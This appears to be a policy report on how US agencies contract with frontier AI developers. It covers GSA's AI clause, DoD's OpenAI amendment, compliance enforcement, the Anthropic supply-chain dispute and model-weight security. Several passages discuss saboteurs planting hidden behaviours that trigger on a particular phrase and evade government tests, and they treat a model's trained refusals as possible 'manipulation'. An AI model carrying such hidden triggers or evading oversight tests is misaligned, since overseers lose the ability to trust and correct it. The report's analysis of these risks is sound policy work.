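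On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a public accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit), but it is not legally enforceable.

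Such an accord avoids most of the obstacles in contract law. A chief executive can make a promise about the whole company, including the training cluster, and nobody has to decide whether the promise falls within the scope of a $2 million agreement. Rivals can sign on the same day, so none of them has to accept costs that the others avoid. The government doesn't have to provide any funding.

But if a company breaks its promise, a contracting officer can't withhold payment or claim damages, because the promise isn't in the contract. The companies also take a risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that anyone who deals with the government must check that the official has authority to bind it. A developer that spent $30 million because a White House adviser asked would have little chance of recovering the money.

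The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and breaking a public commitment on security might count as deception. A secret commitment is much harder to enforce this way, because customers can't rely on a promise they have never seen. If a company broke a secret commitment, officials could still give future work to another company, but they could do that without an accord.

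An accord is more useful if contracting officers turn it into contract terms while the companies still support it. A developer that has publicly accepted an outside auditor would find it awkward to reject the same condition in its next contract modification. The officer would still have to settle what the auditor may inspect and who pays.

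## Two sets of terms that changed: the Pentagon prototype agreements and the GSA clause

Two government buyers changed their terms for AI developers in 2026. DoD privately amended its prototype agreement with OpenAI in February. GSA published a draft clause in March, rewrote it twice, and put it into force in October. GSA's clause sets no rules for guarding a developer's original weights. DoD's agreement might, but the government has redacted too much of it for the public to tell.

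### What DoD and the developers agreed to exchange

The pages The Intercept obtained in September 2026 cover all four 2025 prototype agreements and some later amendments. They include OpenAI's contract for classified networks, but the government had not yet released the equivalent documents for the other companies.

The information-sharing provision let DoD give the companies test data and mission briefings. In return, the companies promised to brief DoD on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, and to comment on its plans for adopting AI. Google was also supposed to brief DoD on adversaries' AI tactics. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would take part in tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate real situations.

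The companies also agreed to forecast the dangers of future models so that DoD could avoid "strategic surprise". The contract language that The Intercept quotes is about what new models might do and doesn't mention how the companies guard them, though the theft of a frontier model by a foreign intelligence service would certainly be a strategic surprise. DoD could still have raised the subject at these meetings, but if it did, Senator Banks apparently hadn't heard the answers when he wrote his October letter.

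Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She prefers independent assessments. Her objection applies to security too, since a developer has a reason to overstate its defences to a customer.

The Intercept does not report any Impact Level requirement in the agreements. DoD did set one for GenAI.mil, the website it opened in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial chatbots. It announced that the tools there were certified for controlled unclassified information and IL5. DoD may have required this certification for entry to the site, in which case it would not have needed to amend a prototype agreement. A developer that wants DoD's whole workforce as users has a good reason to get the authorisation. But an IL5 condition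 does not protect the model weights on the training cluster.

### OpenAI's amendment of 27 February

As the prototype projects went on, new versions of the contracts added deliverables for DoD, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

One amended version of OpenAI's contract is dated 27 February 2026, the day the company and DoD reportedly finalised their deal for classified networks. DoD had a reason to hurry because its talks with Anthropic had just collapsed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed".

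The amendment requires OpenAI to place engineers inside the military to help government staff set up and use the system. They may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyber. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released so far for xAI and Google have no such section.

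OpenAI published some of its terms the next day. When that failed to calm critics, it released an addendum on 2 March. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) describes the additions, which prohibit intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought from brokers, and exclude military intelligence agencies such as the NSA from the contract. These terms all restrict what DoD may do with the model, without specifying how OpenAI must protect it.

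It is unclear how much DoD paid for the extra work. The Intercept gives no sum for the February amendment. At the end of March, the public contract record showed no money added to the original $2 million, but DoD normally withholds contract data for 90 days, so money added in February might not have appeared yet.

Two of the released documents indicate that DoD asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model would refuse military requests. DoD and OpenAI both told The Intercept that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. Both have an interest in saying so, but their account is plausible because negotiators often ask for more than they get. The documents are therefore decent evidence that DoD wanted such a provision at some point, but they don't reliably show what OpenAI signed.

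The dates show that DoD and a developer can change their terms within days when both want a deal. They could therefore add a condition on model weights quickly, although a buyer in a hurry could also leave one out. OpenAI may have accepted such a condition under "System Oversight" or among the redacted deliverables, but "System Oversight" would fit rules on how DoD uses the model at least as well.

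The government has a fair reason to keep the details of a condition on weights secret, since they would help a thief. But DoD could say whether an agreement contains such a condition without publishing its wording, so that Congress and the public would know whether there was one to ask about.

### GSA's draft of 6 March

GSA published its first full draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a week after OpenAI's amendment. Under the draft, the government would own the text its staff typed into a model and the model's answers. Companies could not use either to train or improve their models, and would have to delete both when the contract ended.

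The draft required "logical" separation of government data from other customers' data, which means that software controls and encryption keep the data apart even on shared machines. IL5 is stricter because it uses separate hardware. GSA also wanted "eyes off" handling, which would let a company's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary. The company would have to record each instance in a log the government could see.

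The draft's terms on custom work came closest to protecting model weights. If a company tuned a model for an agency, the government would own the changes, and the company would have to treat the resulting model as the government's confidential information. The company would still own the base model, and GSA set no rules for guarding it.

Two other terms caused much of the trouble that followed. One prohibited foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The other gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the company's own policies. The second term resembles what DoD apparently sought from OpenAI, judging by the disputed drafts. But GSA had posted its version on a public website, so the whole industry could criticise it.

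### Delay and a second draft

GSA gave companies two weeks to comment. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that on 19 March, a day before the deadline, GSA extended the period to 3 April at industry's request and dropped the clause from the next schedule update. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that companies had objected to the draft's breadth, the foreign ban, the unlimited licence and GSA's use of an informal process. The foreign ban was especially easy to criticise because it covered open-source components and research, which AI developers everywhere build on.

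GSA published a very different draft of the clause in the Federal Register on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the agency cited the "complexity of the issue" and left open whether it would issue a deviation, a formal rule or both. In April the law firm Bradley (2026) had told clients, prematurely, that the debate over whether the clause was good policy was "largely over", and that they should use the remaining time to prepare.

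The table compares the two drafts. Its June entries follow Pullin and colleagues and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

| | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI that a schedule supplier provides or uses in its work for GSA | Any GSA contract in which a large language model processes government data, except through common products such as word processors or incidental features |
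| Data separation | Logical separation, with a log of any human access | Logical separation, with technical controls that prevent staff from viewing the data |
| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours, with daily updates; keep logs for 90 days | The same |
| Developers and hosts that signed nothing | The main contractor answers for them | The main contractor passes on duties that depend on each company's role, or gets a written attestation |
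| Foreign components | Banned | Allowed if incidental and free of foreign control |
| Notice and cure | None | The contractor pays shutdown costs only if it fails to fix a problem after written notice |

The June draft covered less, but it applied to more contracts because GSA extended it from the schedules to all the contracts it administers. It was also stricter in places. For example, under the "eyes off" rules, audit logs could no longer display the government's data. This protects the data from curious employees, but it could also make it harder for the company to notice an intruder using an analyst's account, since investigators might not see what the intruder had asked.

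### Developers who signed nothing

Suppose a consulting firm wins an order for a chatbot and builds it on Google's model. Only the firm signs with GSA. Under the March draft, the firm would have been in breach if Google stored a prompt in the wrong place, even though the firm has no control over Google's servers.

GSA tried to fix this in June by defining four roles, each with its own duties: the developer of the model, the operator of the system, the integrator that builds it into a product, and the service provider. The consulting firm would have had to pass the duties for Google's role on to Google or get Google to attest that it met them. The firm would also have had to report any known failure by a company in the chain within 72 hours. Pullin and colleagues thought this still put a heavy burden on the main contractor, because some AI providers may not know that their model supports a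 federal contract.

Trade associations made the same point in August. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the June changes but called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A contractor may use such a model without ever speaking to its developer, let alone getting a signature. PSC also asked GSA to phase the clause in. BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to exempt most service providers, which it said would probably be unable to comply.

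There was still a good case for the clause, because a standard text gives every agency that buys through GSA the same minimum terms, including small agencies that could never negotiate with a frontier developer. An outside suggestion also made the clause better at protecting the government. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a test for records that reveal how the government works. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA adopted something similar. Under the final clause, such records can be sensitive even when they contain no prompts or answers. For example, a foreign intelligence service could infer from a sudden rise in night-time queries from one office that something was about to happen.

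The March draft made the contractor pay reasonable decommissioning costs, the costs of shutting the system down, after a termination for cause. In June GSA added "notice and cure", which meant that it would have to tell the contractor what was wrong and give it a chance to fix the problem before imposing this penalty. GSA also added a cap that the contracting officer would set for each contract. In both drafts, the penalty applied to breaches of the "Unbiased AI Principles", GSA's rules on truthful and politically neutral answers. It did not apply to leaked data, and for a security failure GSA would have had to rely on its ordinary contract rights.

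The law firms disagree about whether the June draft kept the ban on refusals. Letson and colleagues list it among the terms that stayed, while Pullin and colleagues list it among those GSA removed.

### The clause that took effect

GSA issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation and made it effective on 19 October. Contracting officers could use it at once and may also add it to existing contracts, subject to the usual limits on changing a signed contract. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come, so the headline of Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) is slightly misleading.

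The final clause is narrower again. It applies only when the government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of that model. A contractor that uses a chatbot for its own office work is normally exempt. Subcontractors have duties only if they handle government data. GSA capped a company's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the affected order. But it kept the right to suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the company dealt with the problem.

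Some of the drafting looks unfinished. Mondaq notes that the clause still refers to the four roles from June, although GSA deleted their definitions and lists of duties. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that people who had commented on the drafts were relieved to have a final text but worried about how it would work in practice.

By December the clause was in force for new GSA solicitations. GSA was to add it to Schedule contracts through solicitation refreshes and mass modifications, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives 6 November as the planned date for the refresh. In April, Bradley expected suppliers to get 60 days to accept the modification or risk losing their contracts. If GSA kept to that date and the 60-day period, suppliers have until 5 January 2027. It is unclear how many have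 accepted so far.

### Who must report a theft of weights

For model weights, the biggest change between March and October was in the duty to report. The March draft covered "any confirmed or suspected incident", using a 2014 federal law's definition of "incident". That definition includes anything that jeopardises the confidentiality of information or of an information system, whether or not it belongs to the government. Read literally, the draft would have required a developer to report the theft of weights from its training cluster within 72 hours.

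The June wording, which Mondaq quotes, covered incidents affecting companies that handle government data. Under it, a developer that ran its own service for an agency would probably still have had to report a theft from its cluster. The final clause requires a report only if an incident affects a model used for the contract and may affect government data.

The GSA clause prohibits training on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. A thief who copied a commercial model's weights would therefore normally get no government data, and the developer would probably not have to report the theft to GSA. The developer would have to report tampering that could corrupt the model's answers, because those answers are government data.

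GSA may not have intended its March wording to reach so far, and it would have struggled to read all the resulting reports. But it could have kept a short requirement to report the theft of any model it buys. While GSA was narrowing its reporting requirement, Senator Gillibrand was trying to require DoD's suppliers by law to report such thefts.

The final clause largely follows a principle that Bruce Andrews of Nvidia proposed in his comment on the June draft, as Will reports: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This is sensible if only the data needs protection, but it also keeps a developer's training cluster outside the clause, as DoD's older clauses mostly do.

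### A private deal against a public clause

DoD's method was far quicker. OpenAI released its addendum three days after the February amendment, whereas GSA took 227 days to turn its March draft into a clause in force, and most existing suppliers still had to sign it. The three-day figure somewhat understates the time DoD needed, because the two sides had been negotiating before 27 February. GSA also had to write terms that thousands of companies could accept, and it can now put the same text into each new contract.

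GSA's clause applies across its purchasing, including to resellers that have never trained a model, so it reached many more companies than DoD's February amendment, which bound only OpenAI. DoD had to negotiate separately with Google and xAI. However, a private agreement can cover more of a company's systems. OpenAI could agree to isolate its training cluster without anyone first showing that government data was stored there.

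The more than 75 public comments GSA received over the summer made its clause more workable but also weaker. The commenters were right that a total ban on foreign components would have covered ordinary open-source software. But most of them had a direct interest in lighter duties, and GSA could not expect intelligence services to disclose which deletions would help them. In private talks, the developer's bargaining power matters more. DoD needed to replace Anthropic quickly in February, so it was poorly placed to insist on expensive security work.

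As far as the public record shows, only GSA's terms protect anything beyond the government's data, and the added protection is limited. The final clause favours models that US companies develop and operate free of foreign control. This may keep out a supplier controlled by the Chinese government, but not an American company with careless security. The clause also requires companies to tell GSA within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. An insider who tampered with a model would not report it, so GSA's right to run its own automated tests is more useful. The March draft let GSA keep those tests secret, which would make it harder for a saboteur to prepare a model to pass them. Even so, the tests would probably miss a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase.

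A developer could therefore comply fully with GSA's clause and keep its base weights on a poorly secured cluster. OpenAI's agreement with DoD may forbid that, but only someone with an unredacted copy could check.

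## Checking compliance and acting on refusal or breach

An unredacted copy of OpenAI's agreement would show what the company promised, but not whether it complied. DoD has to inspect the company's systems to find out, and it needs a penalty it can impose if the company fails the inspection. DoD designed its existing checks for contractors that hold government documents. It has used its harshest penalty against an AI developer only once, in a dispute unrelated to weak security.

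### Scores, assessors and scans

Most contractors assess their own compliance. Under DoD's scoring method for NIST SP 800-171, a company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters. A company without multifactor authentication, for example, loses five points. Scores can fall as low as minus 203. The company enters its score in a DoD database, and under CMMC a senior official must affirm that the score is accurate. A company can get conditional Level 2 status with as few as 88 points if the rules allow it to fix its remaining gaps later.

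CMMC also provides for outside assessors, private firms that the contractor hires. They read the security plan, interview staff and test some of the controls, for example by asking an administrator to show that an account locks after several failed logins. A firm may not assess a contractor it has advised, which removes one conflict of interest, but the contractor still chooses and pays the assessor. The contractor also proposes the boundary of the system under assessment. An AI developer that keeps government data off its training cluster can leave the cluster outside that boundary, and the assessor will have no reason to examine it.

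DoD's own assessors at the Defense Contract Management Agency examine selected contractors and check the outside assessors' networks. They were also due to carry out the Level 3 assessments. Since the July 2026 pause on Level 3 and outside assessments, new contracts have depended mostly on what companies report about themselves.

Cloud services are monitored more closely. Under FedRAMP's traditional process, a provider scans its service for vulnerabilities every month, reports any it has not yet fixed, and has an independent assessor retest part of the service each year. The monthly scans can find a fault that appears the week after an assessment, which would not show up in a certificate issued for three years.

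AI developers have passed several of these checks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against DoD, records that the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 its model, Claude, was authorised for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5. Cloud hosts and DoD also test each new Claude model before military staff use it, giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to questions but does not supervise the tests.

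The tests examine the finished model, and the authorisations cover the environment where the government uses it. Neither would normally show who at the company can copy the original weights. An assessor could find out by counting the accounts that can read the weights, trying to move a very large file off the cluster, and checking whether a second person had approved recent transfers. This might take only a few days, but DoD would first need a contractual right to enter the building. In a prototype agreement, it would have to negotiate for that right.

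### What inspectors have found

A 2019 audit by DoD's inspector general found security failings in the networks of nine contractors, including missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords and unpatched vulnerabilities. It also found that DoD's contracting offices had not verified whether the companies complied. The auditors did not pick the companies at random, so the results do not give an industry-wide failure rate.

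CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned a 2022 survey of 300 defence contractors, and 87 percent of them reported scores below 70. CyberSheath profits when contractors worry about their scores, but the contractors had little reason to understate them.

Few companies have had an outside assessor confirm their claims of compliance. When DoD began putting CMMC requirements in contracts in November 2025, it expected about 118,000 companies to eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment, but only several hundred had a certificate. The pause has since given the other companies less reason to pay for one.

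MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was minus 142, 246 points lower. The company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena.

### Paying for a false claim

MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which prohibits companies from knowingly submitting false claims for payment to the government. An invoice can be false even if the company delivered the work, if it hid its failure to meet a condition that mattered to the government's decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to check whether its claims are true. A company that breaks the law can owe three times the government's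 loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim.

Insiders often start False Claims Act cases. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, normally between 15 and 30 percent. This gives the government a source of information that an annual self-assessment doesn't provide.

Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought such a suit. The government alleged that a university laboratory ran without antivirus software while doing sensitive DoD research, and that Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist. Georgia Tech's research corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025 without admitting liability.

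The Illumina case is closer to the problem of buying a model because the allegation concerned the security of the supplier's own product. The government alleged that Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, had sold agencies machines whose software had known security weaknesses, while claiming that the software met recognised standards. The company settled for $9.8 million in July 2025, also without admitting liability. The government did not have to show that anyone had broken into a machine.

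None of these companies trains frontier models, and neither do the two aerospace affiliates in the $13 million settlement of November 2026. The act could apply to a frontier developer, including one with a prototype agreement, because it covers any request for federal money. But the developer must have made a promise about security. If no contract mentions the weights on the training cluster, the developer makes no false claim about them by submitting an invoice. S. 5601 would change this by requiring regular certificates from large AI suppliers, because a developer that lied on one could face a fraud case.

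The sums may still be too small to matter. If a developer's false promise cost DoD the full $2 million it had paid, triple damages would come to $6 million, or 0.06 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed in 2025. An agency can also bar a dishonest company from new federal contracts, but this would hurt a developer with mostly commercial customers far less than a specialised defence firm.

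### How the Anthropic dispute began

A developer that openly refuses a new condition has not lied or breached anything, so the False Claims Act is no use against it. DoD faced such a refusal in its dispute with Anthropic over a condition on how the military could use Claude, but it responded with powers that Congress had created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the dispute began in autumn 2025, when DoD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. DoD told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every DoD contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal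 autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's terms for military customers had always contained both limits, so DoD was the party seeking a change. The terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. DoD held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. This is a reasonable concern for a commander who has to know in advance what a system will do. Emil Michael of DoD said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. But the two limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see what DoD's staff typed and had no technical means of enforcing its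 usage policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, DoD might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

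Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

DoD's written justification came afterwards. Michael's four-page memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and he cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk it posed had grown. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about new contract language and said the two sides were "very close here". Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

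### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2010, lets DoD exclude a supplier from work on national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's technology purchases, including as a subcontractor.

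| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, extract data from or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| Finding on alternatives | No less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay if the need is urgent |
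| Result | District court set the designation aside on 27 August | Appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September |

District Judge Rita Lin decided the Section 3252 case in California. By then the government had dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin held that the company was not an adversary in the sense Congress meant, and that the designation was retaliation for public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that Anthropic won four of its five claims. The ruling also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company.

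Lin did not stop DoD from changing suppliers. A government lawyer said the department was still winding down its use of Claude and planned to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of the other statute, Section 4713. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

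Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. The court read the word "manipulate" to include this training. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court asked what a supplier does to a product's function and did not require a bad motive. The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, since a model might refuse an order because of its earlier training. DoD had skipped the required warning, but the court treated this as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

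The evidence of refusals looks weaker in Lin's ruling. The example in the government's briefs involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one adapted for government. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the ruling leaves a contractor with a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds limits into its product (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

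Henderson has the better argument about the consequences. The majority's reading could cover every major developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Whether a company counts as a risk could then depend on whether it accepts DoD's terms. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also warns that the government could use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants. The majority answers that the statute says "any person", and that Congress could have written "adversary" as it did in 2010.

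On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

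At the start of December, the petition was undecided and DoD could still exclude Anthropic under Section 4713. Lin's permanent injunction continued to block the Section 3252 designation and the wider ban. Mondaq advised that contractors did not have to remove Claude unless a DoD contracting officer told them to in writing. DoD had already asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products.

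### Could DoD exclude a developer for weak security?

If a developer refused to restrict who can copy its weights and DoD threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, DoD would have a stronger legal case than it had against Anthropic, at least if its concern was tampering. A foreign intelligence service that could reach a poorly guarded training cluster is plainly an adversary, and it might plant a hidden behaviour in a model before the developer delivers the model to a national security system. This is close to what Congress had in mind in 2010, so even Section 3252 might apply.

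Theft fits the statutes less well. A thief who copies the weights has extracted data, but Section 4713 also requires a risk that someone will spy on, disrupt or manipulate the government's systems or information. DoD could argue that a thief would study the copy to find ways to mislead the government's version. That argument is plausible, but it relies on an extra inference that a court might not accept.

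In either case DoD would have to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. An agreed security condition is a less intrusive measure, so DoD should offer one first and record any refusal by the developer. In the Anthropic case, Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives DoD had considered. DoD would also need evidence about the developer's actual defences, which it doesn't collect in its present checks.

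A designation can exclude a developer but can't make it improve its security. Anthropic kept both its restrictions, and DoD went to other suppliers. A threat is also less effective if the company doubts that complying would end the threat. DoD told Lin's court it was concerned that Anthropic could secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting DoD's terms on 27 February.

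### NSPM-11 and the power to switch off a model

President Trump's June memorandum on military and intelligence AI, NSPM-11, also addresses DoD's fear that a supplier could interfere with a model in use. Section 2(c) prohibits disabling a military system or changing it without approval, and requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary even "possesses the capability" to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarises this requirement as "no 'kill switches'".

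The word "capability" makes this stricter than a ban on switching a model off. A developer can always cut off access to a model on its own servers, even if it has promised not to, so only a copy on machines outside its control would comply. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" its models on DoD's systems, so they already met this standard. A deployed Claude model also stays the same until someone installs a new one, so DoD can approve each change by controlling installation.

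Section 2(c) would not have settled the dispute over Claude's restrictions. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, deliver it openly and never change it afterward. If DoD tests and accepts the model, the developer has not modified anything without approval.

Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2, including when those companies work as subcontractors. Agencies may terminate for default or for convenience, as far as the law allows. Under a standard contract, an agency can terminate for default only if the contractor has failed to meet its obligations, and the contractor may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. An agency can terminate for convenience without such a failure, but the government pays for work already done. Prototype agreements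 have their own negotiated terms on ending the work.

A single refusal to sign a new clause does not seem to be a repeated pattern. A developer that kept pushing unapproved updates into a military system would be a clearer case. Section 2(c) calls for rigorous measures to protect the confidentiality and integrity of AI systems, so an agency could try to use section 3(b) against a company that repeatedly neglected security. But that duty falls on the agencies, and the memorandum sets no standard for how well a company must guard its original weights.

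Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year for reasons such as operational needs or testing. They must personally report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days of granting it. A waiver would be useful when the military can't replace a model quickly, but the supplier would then learn that the agency still needs the model.

### Who needs whom

A prototype agreement gives DoD little financial power over a developer, because the sums are small compared with commercial revenue. But Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with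 the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to DoD.

Most of that pressure came from Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic and from the damage to its reputation. Lin's injunction lifted the ban. Under Section 4713, DoD can still exclude a developer from its own contracts and from its contractors' work for it. This matters much more to a company that sells through defence firms than to one whose customers are mainly banks and software companies.

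DoD also needs the models, and it took months to replace Claude. While the dispute continued, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. A developer that sees this will reasonably doubt that the government is prepared to give up its models.

DoD could turn to OpenAI and the other companies it had signed for its classified networks. Section 4(a) of NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt models from multiple vendors faster. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blames the previous administration's policy for "single-vendor dependencies". If DoD could move its work between suppliers in weeks instead of months, it could negotiate more firmly with each.

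Competition among developers may give DoD less leverage over security than it did over permitted uses. Rivals could accept "all lawful uses" without rebuilding anything, so Anthropic's refusal gave them an easy way to win business. Isolating a training cluster would be expensive for every developer and would slow its research. If DoD demanded it from all frontier developers, they might all refuse, and DoD could not exclude them all without giving up frontier AI.

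But a developer would find it harder to defend a refusal to guard its weights. Anthropic could explain its position to customers and staff as a matter of principle, and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. Few people would support a company that refused to protect its weights. Developers also have commercial reasons to prevent theft of their weights, so a dispute over security would probably be about cost and delay, which money can settle. DoD could pay one developer to meet the condition first. Once it had a compliant supplier, it could credibly threaten to drop the others.

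## How Britain and Australia set and raise security terms

A US contracting officer who wants stricter security after signing usually has to get the developer to agree. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) writes the power to raise its requirements into its contracts. Since December 2025 its cyber standard has also applied to a supplier's own essential systems, even if they hold no MOD data. Neither feature is specific to AI, but together they come closer to protecting model weights than the American clauses do. Australia instead makes companies join a security programme before they do sensitive work, and keeps checking them while they are members.

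### From risk assessment to contract condition

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model*, the ministry's buying team starts by completing an online risk assessment. The assessment gives the contract a cyber risk profile, from Level 0 to Level 3, which the team normally states in the invitation to tender. Each level has a list of controls in Defence Standard 05-138, now in its fourth issue.

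| Profile | Assessed cyber risk | What the supplier must show |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Very low | Basic security practices |
| Level 1 | Low to moderate | A comprehensive security programme |
| Level 2 | High | Advanced oversight and planning |
| Level 3 | Substantial | Expert, layered defences against new and evolving threats |

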